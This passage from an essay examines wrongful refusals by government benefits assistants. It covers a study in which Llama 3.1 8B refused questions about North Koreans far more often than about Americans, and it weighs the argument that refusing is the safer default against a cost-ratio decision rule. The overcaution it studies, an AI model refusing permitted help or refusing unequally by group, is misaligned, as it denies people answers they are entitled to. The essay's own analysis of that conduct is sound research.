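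The models should have refused every request, so none of these refusals was wrongful. The groups with fewer refusals were at a disadvantage, because the models wrote abuse about them more often. The study shows that changing only the name of the group in a request can change whether a model refuses. It does not show that a harmless question about a Mexican family is more likely to be refused.

There is some evidence of the same effect on harmless questions. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, cite earlier research in which Llama 2 refused non-toxic prompts far more often when they contained names associated with Muslims than names associated with white people. People using a public service sometimes have to name a nationality or religion to ask their question.

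### A disparity that seven bias tests missed

Kashif and colleagues also checked whether the usual bias tests would detect such a gap. They collected 720 responses from three small models to questions about Americans and North Koreans with current or past mental health conditions. Half the questions asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person, and the other half asked what to do in cases such as an application for housing assistance.

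The researchers confirmed 154 refusals, all from Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 3 and Mistral answered everything.

| Llama's refusals | About North Koreans | About Americans | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How would you feel? | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| What should happen? | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

Some of these refusals may have been reasonable. A model has no feelings to report about a lodger, and half of the questions about what to do concerned declining to help the person. But those reasons apply equally to both nationalities, so they do not explain the gap.

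Researchers who test models for bias often discard refusals before scoring, because a reply like "I can't assist with that request" has no content to judge. Here that step would have removed the entire disparity. Kashif and colleagues therefore put the refusals back and scored them with seven instruments: two dictionaries of biased or hurtful words, one classifier trained to spot toxic comments, and four language models acting as judges. The table shows how many refusals each one flagged as biased.

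| Instrument | "How would you feel?" | "What should happen?" |
|---|---|---|
| HurtLex (dictionary) | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B (judge) | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 4.3B (judge) | 86% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (judge) | 14% | 9% |
| Bias-Lexicon (dictionary) | 2% | 3% |
| Mistral 7.2B (judge) | 2% | 0% |
| toxic-bert (classifier) | 0% | 0% |

None of the seven detected the disparity. HurtLex appeared to only because its word list includes "can", which matched every "I can't". Without that entry, it flagged at most about a quarter of the refusals, and the apparent disparity disappeared. The two Gemma judges flagged most replies of any kind, so they could not distinguish between the nationalities.

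Adding the refusals made some results worse by understating the disparity between groups. On the "feel" questions, the Llama judge had flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans, but the ratio fell to 2.03 with refusals included. To see why, suppose a model gets 100 questions about each nationality. It answers 90 about Americans, and a judge flags 18 (20%). It answers 50 about North Koreans, and the judge flags 20 (40%), so the ratio is 2. If the judge treats every refusal as unbiased, the rates become 18% and 20%, and the ratio falls to 1.1. The disparity almost disappears because the model refused more questions about North Koreans.

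A better judge would not solve this problem, because one refusal doesn't show how often the model refuses questions about each group. "I can't assist with that request" reads the same whether the question was about an American or a North Korean. The Llama judge described the refusal as unequal service in 10 of the 154 cases, but it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans. Detecting unequal service requires counting refusals for each group and comparing the totals. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting those counts beside the bias scores for completed answers.

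Refusals can also be miscounted. The original search missed twenty of Llama's refusals about North Koreans because it looked only for a straight apostrophe in "can't", and those refusals used a curly one. If the researchers had not corrected this, the ratio for the "what should happen" questions would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

The study shows that this blind spot exists, but not that it is common. All three models were small and compressed, and only one, Llama 3.1 8B, refused anything. That model also refused more court paragraphs than any other in the criminal-law study, so it may be unusually prone to refusing. It may also have refused because it associates North Korea with sanctions, which would be a different problem from prejudice against North Koreans.

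### The argument that hurdles screen out people who need help least

Whether unequal recovery is a problem depends partly on who gives up. In 1982 the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that an inconvenient application process can be useful if it mostly deters people with little need. The government cannot easily observe need, but people with well-paid work lose more by spending an afternoon in a queue. If they stay away, the government can spend more on those who still apply.

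Suppose a benefit is worth $50 and applying takes two hours. Someone who could earn $30 an hour would give up $60 in earnings to apply, so she doesn't bother, while someone who could earn $8 an hour would give up only $16 and applies. The time needed to apply therefore screens out the higher earner without any official checking incomes.

The result depends on the hurdle costing the better-off person more. Suppose the government replaces the queue with a complicated form that takes the higher earner one hour and the lower earner eight. The form costs the higher earner $30 and the lower earner $64, so only the higher earner applies. In the appendix to *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Deshpande and Li show mathematically that the Nichols and Zeckhauser model can give this opposite result if the hurdle demands mental effort instead of time. Behavioural economists have argued that this often happens,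 because poverty takes up so much of people's attention that they fail to do things that would greatly benefit them.

### Closed offices and offers of help

Deshpande and Li tested the argument using 118 closures of US Social Security field offices. Staff at these offices help people apply for disability benefits but don't make the medical decisions. The researchers compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later.

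Applications fell by 10% after a closure, but the number of people who were awarded benefits fell by 16%. If closures had mainly deterred people who did not qualify, awards would have fallen by less than applications. The effects also differed between groups:

| Group | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 14% |
| High school graduates | 7% |
| College graduates | 5% |
| Never approved | 5% |
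| Approved only on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at first, improvement possible | 17% |
| Approved at first, improvement not expected | 3% |

The most severely disabled people mostly applied anyway. Those who gave up often had a good but less obvious claim and little education. Applications also fell more among people who did not speak English, but that estimate was too imprecise to show a real difference.

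Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the decline to crowding at neighbouring offices, 42% to other difficulties of switching offices and only 4% to longer drives. Areas around the neighbouring offices lost recipients too, even though their own offices stayed open. The average wait for a visitor rose by only about five minutes. Lost time alone would explain the fall in applications only if people on the verge of applying valued their time at about $100 an hour, far more than most of them earned, so confusion and discouragement probably mattered as well.

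*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports results closer to what Nichols and Zeckhauser predicted. The experiment involved about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for SNAP but not enrolled. One group received a letter about their likely eligibility, another received the letter and an offer of help by phone, and a third received nothing.

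| Group | Enrolled within nine months | Average monthly benefit of those who enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | $146 |
| Letter | 11% | $115 |
| Letter and help | 18% | $101 |

SNAP pays less to people with higher incomes, so the falling averages mean the extra people who enrolled were less poor. If the people who would have enrolled anyway still did so, those who enrolled because of the letter and help received roughly $80 a month. They were also healthier than people who enrolled without any contact, and more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. These differences imply that the hurdle had been keeping out people with less need.

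But about 70% of the people who got a letter never phoned, and they seemed needier than those who did. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also found signs that the needier people were, the more they underestimated what they would gain by applying. This kind of offer did not reach many of the neediest, so the results do not show that people who stay out of SNAP can manage without it.

### Why the results differ

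The studies examined different hurdles facing different people. Office closures took help away from people making complicated claims that could be worth thousands of dollars a year. People with little education had probably relied on that help most. The Pennsylvania letters offered help to people who were not applying, but they had to open the letter and call to get it. Many of those who called were eligible for a small payment, which was worth claiming only once it became easy.

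An Indonesian experiment that Deshpande and Li summarize also supports Nichols and Zeckhauser. When the government required households to apply for a welfare programme in person, instead of enrolling them automatically, the requirement disproportionately screened out richer households. Applying in person mainly takes time, as in the original argument. Deshpande and Li conclude that the effect of a hurdle probably depends on what it requires of applicants and on who is close to giving up.

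An assistant's refusal seems more like an office closure than a missing letter, because the person has already asked for help and the other channels may be crowded or, for people with little education or weak English, hard to use. After the office closures, online applications rose by 14%, and high school graduates accounted for most of the increase. People who had not finished high school lost the most from the closures but made less use of online applications.

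The comparison is imperfect because people who use an assistant can at least type a question, and some of those who visit an office cannot. Still, wrongful refusals would be hard to defend as a way of directing help to the needy, because a guardrail blocks people for their wording or subject, whereas a queue deters them according to what their time is worth.

Given the Pennsylvania results, fixing refusals may do the most for people who are already able to use an assistant. Among people in the experiment who phoned, 23% of those who received only the letter enrolled, compared with 45% of those who also had someone help them apply. Some claimants will need a person to help with the form even after the assistant has answered their question correctly.

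### Language barriers in benefits chatbots

Many people with limited English cannot ask a benefits chatbot anything in their own language. *Invisible Barriers* (Salas, Rivera and Singh, 2025), a study summarized by Rutgers University, reviewed 56 SNAP websites run by American states and territories. Only 11 had a chatbot, and four of those supported Spanish. The chatbots often misunderstood nuanced questions, especially in Spanish. The summary does not include failure rates. States may have added or replaced chatbots since the study appeared in October 2025.

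An English-only chatbot could have no wrongful refusals because Spanish speakers never use it. A deployer would have to compare the chatbot's users with the people the programme serves to notice who is missing.

Offering another language can also introduce new refusals. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for community health workers in India, known as ASHAs. In a pilot, the chatbot answered "I don't know" to 75 of 374 questions. It gave one of these replies because the system had translated the workers' title as "hope", the meaning of "asha" in Hindi, before searching for an answer. The developers then gave the model both the original Hindi question and the English translation, so that a mistake in one would not hide what the user had asked.

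## Whether refusing is the safer default

People with little education or weak English lose most when an assistant refuses to help them, but they may also be the least able to spot a wrong answer. A cautious official could therefore argue that the kindest policy is to refuse whenever there is doubt.

The full argument has five premises:

1. A refused person is no worse off than before she asked.
2. She can ask somewhere else.
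3. A wrong answer does more harm than a refusal and is harder to undo.
4. People trust official answers, so official errors spread.
5. The state answers for what it says more than for what it leaves unsaid.

The US Supreme Court case *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) shows why the argument for refusing by default is attractive. Charles Richmond, a former US Navy welder, received a federal disability pension because of poor eyesight and drove a school bus part-time. In 1986, when he was offered overtime, he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing his pension. The specialist told him that the pension would stop only if he earned at least 80% of the pay for his old job two years in a row, and gave him an official form with the same rule. But Congress had already cut the period to one year in 1982. Richmond took the overtime and lost six months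 of payments, worth $3,993.

His earnings that year were about $7,400 above his recent average, so the extra work more than covered the loss. But with the right answer he could have stopped just below the limit and kept the pension too. A refusal might also have served him better. The board that heard his first appeal noted that he would presumably have learned of the change if he had asked the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran the pension.

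### What "no worse off" is compared with

If an assistant adds to existing services, a user who is refused loses little more than the time it took to ask. For example, if a council adds an assistant to its website and leaves its phone line and front desk unchanged, everyone still has every option they had before.

Refusals can leave some people worse off than if the assistant had never existed when the assistant replaces another service. Suppose 1,000 people phone a department each week and 700 get an answer. The department launches an assistant that correctly answers 880 of them and refuses 120. It then cuts its phone staff, so that only 30% of callers get an answer. Of the 120 people refused, 36 now get an answer by phone, whereas 84 would have before the cuts. The public as a whole is better off, because 916 people get an answer instead of 700, but among those refused, 48 fewer people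 get one.

A defender of refusal could blame the harm to those 48 people on the staff cuts rather than the refusals, and that may be fair. But the same department made both decisions, and it probably cut the staff because the assistant seemed to be handling the questions. A deployer that relies on the older routes to help people the assistant refuses has to keep paying for those routes.

### Whether people can ask elsewhere

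People in Missouri and Canada often could not get through by phone, and Canadian agents answered many general questions wrongly. Some users who are refused an answer will turn to a commercial chatbot, but the models in the CitizenQuery tests hardly ever gave "I don't know" as an answer. If a government assistant refuses even though it has the right page, it may push the user towards a system that guesses. The user may then be misinformed without the error appearing in the deployer's records.

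The Supreme Court acknowledged in Richmond's case that if agencies gave less information, it would most hurt people who could not afford private advice, such as that of a lawyer or an accountant.

Still, Richmond's experience shows the value of a good referral. OPM ran the pension scheme, not the Navy specialist. Sending a user to the office with the right knowledge is better than guessing, provided that the office answers. Telling her "Please consult a professional" is much less useful than naming that office.

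### Reversible and irreversible losses

Both errors can cause losses that are easy to put right and losses that are not.

| Error | Easy to put right | Hard to put right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | A man applies for a benefit he cannot get and wastes an evening | A woman resigns because the assistant wrongly told her she could draw her pension early |
| Refusal | A driver finds the page himself and renews his licence two days later | A claimant misses the last day for an appeal |

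The premise that wrong answers are harder to undo than refusals is strongest when the user is about to take a step she cannot reverse and loses nothing by waiting. A refusal then keeps her options open. But if a deadline is approaching, doing nothing may be irreversible too, and a refusal makes her more likely to do nothing.

The law can also make a loss reversible. In 1989 Congress gave people a remedy if wrong information from the Social Security Administration (SSA) had stopped them from applying for a benefit. The SSA's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation* describes a widow who asks about a widow's benefit at 60. An employee wrongly tells her that she must be 62, so she waits two years. When she applies, the agency can treat her application as if she had made it at 60.

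The widow could recover two years of payments because the employee misled her, but she might have recovered nothing if the employee had refused to answer. This is the opposite of what the premise predicts. The rule covers "incorrect, misleading, or incomplete" information given in reply to a specific question. The staff manual, the Social Security Administration's *Misinformation* (2023), counts some omissions, such as when an employee tells a caller that his own income is too high for a benefit but doesn't mention that his disabled daughter may qualify. But a flat refusal gives no information that could be incomplete.

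It is unclear whether the rule would cover an AI assistant. It applies only when an SSA employee gave the misinformation, and the manual excludes general information on the agency's website. A chatbot's reply to a personal question fits neither description well. If an agency replaced staff with an assistant and left such a rule unchanged, it could unintentionally remove the remedy.

### How official errors spread

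Many people trust an answer because it comes from the government, and an assistant can repeat the same mistake to thousands of them. Richmond's form, an example from before AI, was correct when OPM wrote it in 1981 and wrong from 1982, but Navy staff were still giving out its rule in January 1987. An assistant that relies on an outdated page would repeat the error much faster.

An assistant can repeat a wrongful refusal to many users, just as it can repeat a wrong answer. For example, an instruction not to discuss appeals turns away everyone who asks about them. A single mistake in a central system is also easier to correct than hundreds of separate mistakes by staff, because the deployer can fix it once and, if users were signed in, write to those who received the wrong answer.

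The best argument for refusing by default is that a person who is refused at least knows she has no answer, while a person who is misled has no reason to keep looking and can be harmed before anyone notices the error. This advantage holds only if the assistant says openly that it is refusing, rather than giving a reply that only looks like an answer.

### Doing harm and failing to help

Most people judge a man who pushes a stranger into a river more harshly than one who walks past a stranger already drowning, even if both strangers die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, see no moral difference between doing harm and merely allowing it, while almost all of their opponents do. If there is a difference, a wrong answer resembles the push and a refusal resembles walking past, so a government should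 accept some extra losses from refusals to avoid causing losses itself.

But a public body with a duty to inform people is more like a lifeguard than a passer-by. A lifeguard who watches someone drown has failed at the job, and people swim partly because a lifeguard is there. Similarly, people rely on a benefits office to explain its rules, and nobody else can explain them with the same authority.

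The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it still matters when there is a duty to help. A lifeguard does something worse by drowning a swimmer than by failing to save one. A duty to inform also does not require an assistant to guess. When it does not know the answer, it should refer the person to someone who can help, as a lifeguard who cannot reach a swimmer should call a colleague.

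Some refusals are hard to describe as merely failing to help. The output check in GOV.UK Chat can discard a correct answer after the system has written it, which seems closer to blocking help than to failing to offer it. A department that closes its phone line, and whose assistant then refuses a question, has also taken away help that people relied on. For a body with a duty to inform, the moral difference between causing harm and failing to help could reasonably decide a close case, but it is too weak to justify refusing by default.

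### Wrong and missing advice in law

Richmond argued that the government should honour the advice it had given him. The Supreme Court ruled against him 7–2. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only if Congress has authorised them, and Congress had denied the pension to anyone who earned too much. Congress had also excluded claims for misrepresentation from the law that lets people sue over wrongs by federal officials. Justice Marshall replied in dissent that the Court had left open the possibility of claims like Richmond's for almost 30 years, with no noticeable drain on public money.

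Kennedy also worried that agencies facing liability would cut back the information they gave, and that the result might be "not more reliable advice, but less advice". The majority therefore left Richmond with the loss partly to keep agencies answering questions. The ruling covers only claims for federal money that a statute does not allow. But for a federal benefits agency, fear of having to pay such claims is a poor reason to make an assistant refuse.

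German law treats missing advice much more seriously. *Die Beratungspflicht gemäß § 14 SGB I* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2021), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, explains that section 14 of the first book of the Social Code gives everyone a right to advice about their social rights and duties. The advice must be correct, clear and complete, and a leaflet is usually not enough. The office must sometimes advise people who have not asked, for example when it is handling their case and can see an option that any sensible person would take.

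If an office breaks this duty, the claimant may have a restoration claim, a remedy that the social courts developed. She has to show three things:

- The office gave wrong advice or failed to give advice that it owed her.
- This led her to make a mistake, such as applying late.
- She lost out as a result, for example by missing payments.

She does not have to show that the office was at fault, but her claim fails if she contributed to the loss deliberately or through gross negligence. If her claim succeeds, the office must put her in the position she would have been in with proper advice. The Bundessozialgericht (2011), Germany's highest social court, applied these principles to a job centre's duty to tell people that they need to reapply for unemployment benefit. The Bundessozialgericht (2023) later held that care insurers must tell people about approved services that offer support in everyday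 life.

The remedy is limited to official acts that produce a lawful result, according to instructions from the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the federal employment agency. An office can treat a late application as on time, but it is less clear that it could ignore earnings like Richmond's. He might have had to seek damages instead, which requires proof that an official acted negligently or deliberately. An office may also decline some questions, such as a young person's about an old-age pension, and refer people to another office for matters outside its responsibility. But a German agency whose assistant wrongly refused to answer a question about a deadline could face much the same claim as one whose assistant gave the wrong date.

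Britain has acknowledged a failure to inform people without compensating them for it. A 1995 law raised the age at which women could draw the State Pension from 60 to 65 in stages. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Women's State Pension age and associated issues* reports that research in 2004 showed the news was not reaching the people who needed it most. The Department for Work and Pensions did not take proper account of this in 2005. In November 2006 it proposed writing to the women affected, but it did nothing about the proposal until December 2007. The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, called this maladministration and found that it had denied women chances to make informed decisions but had not caused them direct financial loss.

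In *Government's new decision* (UK Government, 2026), published in January, ministers accepted that the letters had gone out 28 months late. The ombudsman would have recommended between £1,000 and £2,950 for each of the six women whose complaints it examined, but it cannot enforce its recommendations. In *Government response to Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's (PHSO) Investigation*, McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, apologised but refused compensation. He argued that most of the women already knew the pension age was rising and that most would not have read and remembered an earlier letter. A flat payment would cost up to £10.3 billion, and nobody could reliably check what millions of women had known some 20 years earlier.

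The government still held to that decision in October 2026, according to UK Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026). UK Parliament's *Women against State Pension Inequality* (2026) shows that the campaign group of that name was also continuing its legal challenge. mallowstreet's *Waspi offers to settle out of court amid judicial review claim* reports that DWP's plan for improving its communications, published in June, includes letters to people ahead of their State Pension age of 67. The plan to send these letters is hard to reconcile with the argument that earlier letters would have made little difference.

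McFadden's reasons would be weaker if an assistant had refused a question. Someone who types a question about her pension age wants the answer and will probably read it. The log records what she asked and when, but it would still be difficult to prove what she would have done with the answer. Whether the state is held more responsible for what it says than for what it leaves unsaid depends on the country. The US Supreme Court left Richmond with the loss from wrong advice, Germany can remedy both wrong advice and missing information, and Britain has apologised for missing information without paying compensation.

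### Why officials notice one error more than the other

Even if the law treats both errors alike, officials may not, because wrong answers are easier to see than wrongful refusals. Drug approval is the best-known example. If a regulator approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and their families can complain. If it delays a good drug, some patients die whom the drug would have saved, but usually nobody can tell which ones.

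In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative, because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey an award. Her caution was right, but officials are unlikely to win awards for approving good drugs early, so they have a reason to be cautious even when delay leads to deaths. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 people a year and kill 20 through a side effect. Two more years of trials would prevent 40 deaths, but 2,000 people whom the drug would have saved would die. Newspapers could name only the people killed by the side effect after an early approval.

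Assistants create a similar imbalance. Journalists could print the MyCity chatbot's wrong answers about tips and rent, but someone who gives up on a benefit after a refusal seldom knows there is anything to report. Officials who worry about headlines will therefore tend to make assistants refuse too much. Refusals do sometimes attract attention, as when Which? described GOV.UK Chat's silence on inheritance tax. Missing information can even become a national issue if it affects a large group with something in common, such as women born in the 1950s, but people refused by an assistant usually have no such link.

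A drug regulator also has a better reason to wait than a deployer does, because further trials during the delay can show whether the drug is safe. An assistant can refuse the same question for a year without anyone learning whether its answer would have been right, unless staff review the refusals.

### The *Mathews v. Eldridge* test

American courts have a method for deciding how careful an agency must be before it takes away a benefit. The Supreme Court set it out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), and a federal court later used it against Missouri's food assistance agency. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 officials reviewed his medical records, concluded that he was no longer disabled and stopped the payments. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first.

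The Supreme Court set out three factors for courts to weigh:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and how much extra safeguards would probably help
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

Eldridge lost by six votes to two. He would have received full back pay if he had won a later hearing, and the decision to end his benefits rested mainly on doctors' reports, which the Court considered fairly reliable. FindLaw's summary adds that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, partly because recipients were close to destitution and many could not put their case well in writing. The concern about writing also applies to a service that requires people to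 type their questions.

A chatbot's refusal is rarely an official decision about a benefit, so the test will seldom apply to it directly. Deployers can still use the test to judge what an extra safeguard would achieve, instead of assuming that one kind of error is always worse. Suppose an assistant refuses 1,000 questions a month about renewing food assistance, and 100 of the people asking lose $600 each as a result. If a caseworker called everyone back within a day, only 30 would lose the money. The calls would cost $15,000 and save people $42,000. If the refused questions were about parking permits and each loss was $20, the same calls would save only $1,400. Courts do not reduce the test to a sum like this, and hunger does harm beyond the lost money, but the example shows why the two services need different safeguards.

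### Services where the argument holds

Refusal is the safer default when the user is about to do something irreversible, can wait, and can reach a competent person. Someone with a pending immigration application might ask whether she can travel abroad. A wrong "yes" could end the application, while postponing a holiday for a week to speak to an adviser would do little harm. Refusal is also safer when someone asks whether to take a whole pension as cash. An assistant for officials should also refuse to put a witness's address in a letter if it is unclear who may see the letter.

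The argument that refusing is safer fails when people ask how to rebook an interview, challenge a decision or find out whether help is available. Waiting can cost them money they are entitled to, and the phone line may not help. The argument is also weak for routine questions about licences or office hours, where a wrong answer usually does little damage and frequent refusals make the service pointless. When an official asks for a draft and will check it against the file, refusing prevents little harm, though it would prevent more if officials stopped checking.

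Some services combine an irrevocable decision with a short deadline. A person whose immigration appeal is due tomorrow could lose her case because of either a wrongful refusal or a harmful answer. The assistant should give her the parts of the answer it can support, tell her plainly what is missing and refer her to a person that day. An uncertain adviser could have handled Richmond's question in much the same way, by telling him that there was an earnings limit and that he should check the current rule with OPM before accepting the overtime.

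## How to set the relative cost of the two errors

A deployer that doesn't refuse by default still has to decide how much risk of a harmful answer to accept. Decision theory has a simple rule for this, based on how likely the answer is to be harmful, how bad a harmful answer would be and how bad a wrongful refusal would be.

### The decision rule

Suppose an assistant has drafted an answer. Let *q* be the chance that the answer is harmful, *H* the cost of a harmful answer compared with refusing, and *R* the cost of refusing when the answer was good. Answering has an expected cost of *q* × *H*. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *R*, because the refusal withholds a good answer with probability 1 − *q*. Answering is therefore better when

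*q* × *H* < (1 − *q*) × *R*

which rearranges to

*q* < *R* ÷ (*R* + *H*)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, which equals 1 ÷ (1 + *k*) and depends only on the cost ratio, *k* = *H* ÷ *R*. If a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 10%. Ten answers at that risk would, on average, include nine good ones, which avoid a loss of 9*R*, and one harmful one, which causes a loss of 9*R*, so answering and refusing are equally good.

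| Cost ratio *k* | Answering threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

Any fixed level of caution implies a relative weight for the two errors, even if nobody chose it. A deployer that refuses whenever the risk of harm is above 2% treats one harmful answer as being as bad as 49 wrongful refusals. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) points out that standard statistical software gives both kinds of error equal weight, which is usually not what the people affected want.

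Machine learning researchers call declining to answer the "reject option", and they have used a version of this rule since Chow published it in 1970. In Chow's version, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, and the system should reject when its chance of being wrong is at least *c*. For an assistant, *c* is the same as the answering threshold. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets *c* vary from case to case, which suits a public service because refusing a question about a deadline does more harm on a Friday evening, when the phone line is closed, than on a Tuesday morning.

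*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic in a proposal for scoring language models. It argues that models guess too much because most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The cost ratio is then zero, so a guess can only raise the score. The paper suggests telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target *t*. A correct answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, which matches a cost ratio of 9 and a 10% threshold.

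Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That is a good reason not to try it in a general benchmark, but a benefits agency has a better chance because it knows what its assistant is for, roughly who uses it and how much the benefits are worth.

### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are invented. A claimant asks an assistant whether a part-time course affects her benefit. If it wrongly refuses, she spends £6 worth of time looking elsewhere, and there is a 5% chance that she abandons a £2,000 claim. So

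*R* = £6 + 0.05 × £2,000 = £106

On average, a wrong answer would leave her £300 worse off than a refusal. This average includes wrong answers that do no damage, so *q* can be the chance that the answer is wrong. The threshold is 106 ÷ (106 + 300), or 26%.

If the agency improves its phone line and the chance of her abandoning the claim falls to 0.5%, *R* falls to £16 and the threshold to 16 ÷ 316, or 5%. An assistant with a 10% chance of being wrong should then refer her to the phone line, although it should have answered her itself before the improvement.

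Strictly, *H* should change as well, because it measures how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal, and refusals now do less damage. A wrong answer was originally £406 worse than a good one. If that is still true, a wrong answer is now £390 worse than a refusal, and the threshold is 4%. The correction is small here, but a deployer should re-estimate both costs when it changes its other services.

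The table shows what happens to the original 26% threshold if one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Threshold if halved | Threshold if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Time lost (£6) | 26% | 27% |
| Chance of abandoning the claim (5%) | 16% | 41% |
| Value of the claim (£2,000) | 16% | 41% |
| Cost of a wrong answer (£300) | 41% | 15% |

The time lost hardly matters. The value of the claim matters a lot, but the agency can look it up. The agency should therefore put most of its research into the chance of abandonment and the cost of a wrong answer. The chance of abandonment is especially uncertain, because the experiments on letters and interviews did not involve an assistant.

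Precise estimates are often unnecessary. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising spending proposals, tells officials to calculate switching values, which show how far an input would have to move to change the decision. If the assistant has a 10% chance of being wrong, answering is better as long as *R* is above £33, which requires a chance of abandonment above about 1.4%. Answering is therefore better whether the true chance is 3% or 8%, and the agency doesn't need to know which. *q* doesn't need a precise estimate either, because the system only has to determine which side of the threshold it is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains for Chow's rule.

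### Choosing a ratio without pricing each error

A deployer can also estimate the ratio directly. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), a paper on factory quality control, suggests treating approving a bad process as at least 20 times as costly as rejecting a good one for safety-critical parts, and often 5 to 10 times as costly for consumer goods. These figures show that an industry can agree on rough ratios without pricing every accident, though the figures themselves don't transfer to benefits advice.

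*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) describes another method, which is to ask people which of two concrete results is worse. If a panel of claimants and advisers would rather see 30 people wrongly refused than 2 harmed by wrong answers, it considers one harm more than 15 times as bad as one wrongful refusal. If it would also rather see 2 people harmed than 60 wrongly refused, the ratio is below 30. The threshold must then be between about 3% and 6%, which may be precise enough to choose a setting.

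A public body that agrees on a ratio can still misapply it. Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department decided that failing to predict a homicide was 10 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009) criticises the forecasting model that researchers built for the department. The model produced roughly ten false alarms for each missed homicide, which the researchers took as a sign that they had applied the ratio correctly. But a 10:1 ratio means flagging anyone whose risk is above 1 in 11, however many errors of each kind result. In a test on 33,190 cases, the model did worse by the department's ratio than flagging nobody would have. It missed 198 homicides and wrongly flagged 2,193 people, which is equivalent to 4,173 false alarms. Flagging nobody would have missed all 348 homicides, equivalent to 3,480 false alarms.

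A deployer with a ratio of 9 should likewise compare how many harmful and sound answers each extra step of caution blocks, rather than aim for nine wrongful refusals per harmful answer. In the first section's invented example, a stricter guardrail blocked 30 more harmful drafts and 130 more sound ones. The stricter setting is worthwhile only if the cost ratio is above 130 ÷ 30, or about 4.3. This comparison also works for guardrails that return only a pass or a fail.

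### Requests that might be misused

When an accurate answer could help someone do harm, *q* is the chance that the person asking has bad intentions. *H* includes only the harm that the answer adds.

Suppose people ask a benefits assistant how the department checks claimants' earnings, and 2% of them want to hide income to get an extra £5,000 in benefits. The other 98% want to report their earnings correctly, and a refusal costs each of them £20. If the department already publishes the information, an answer might raise a dishonest person's chance of success by only one percentage point, so *H* is 1% of £5,000, or £50. The threshold is 20 ÷ 70, or 29%, and the assistant should answer because 2% is below it.

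If the information is confidential and would raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points, *H* is £1,500 and the threshold falls to 1.3%. The assistant should now refuse, even though the same people are asking the same question. A request for help forging a payslip is easier to decide, because hardly anyone has a legitimate need for it and refusing does almost no harm.

The rule also helps to judge a guardrail that blocks many innocent people. A filter in an earlier example wrongly blocked 101 people for each harmful request it caught, so it does more good than harm only if the cost ratio is above 101. The ratio for the published information on earnings checks is 2.5, so the filter would do far more harm than good there. But disclosing the address of a women's refuge could lead to a killing, so 101 wrongful blocks may be justified to prevent one disclosure.

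### Income weights

In the worked example, the claimant loses £2,000 if she gives up, but the government keeps the money. HM Treasury describes payments that only move money between the government and the public as economic transfers, and lets officials include them in an economic appraisal or leave them out. If the agency left out the unclaimed benefit, *R* would fall to £6 and the threshold to 2%, and the assistant would refuse far more often. Parliament has decided that people who qualify should get the money, so the agency should count the claimant's loss in full.

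A pound also matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. HM Treasury lets officials allow for this with a welfare weight:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

The group's income and the national median income are both adjusted for household size. For a group with half the median income, the weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.5, so a loss of £100 counts as about £250. For a group with twice the median, the same loss counts as about £41. Officials must also show the unweighted figures.

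The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 for a closely related purpose and cites estimates of up to 1.5. An exponent of 1.0 would give the poorer group a weight of 2.0, and 1.5 would give it a weight of 2.8.

Weights do not change the threshold if the same person bears both costs, because the same weight multiplies both *R* and *H*. They matter when an error harms someone else. Suppose a landlord asks whether he may turn away a tenant who receives rental assistance. A refusal costs the landlord £40, and a wrong answer costs the tenant £400. The unweighted threshold is 40 ÷ 440, or 9%. If the landlord's group has twice the median income and the tenant's has half, the weighted costs are about £16 and £985, and the threshold falls below 2%.

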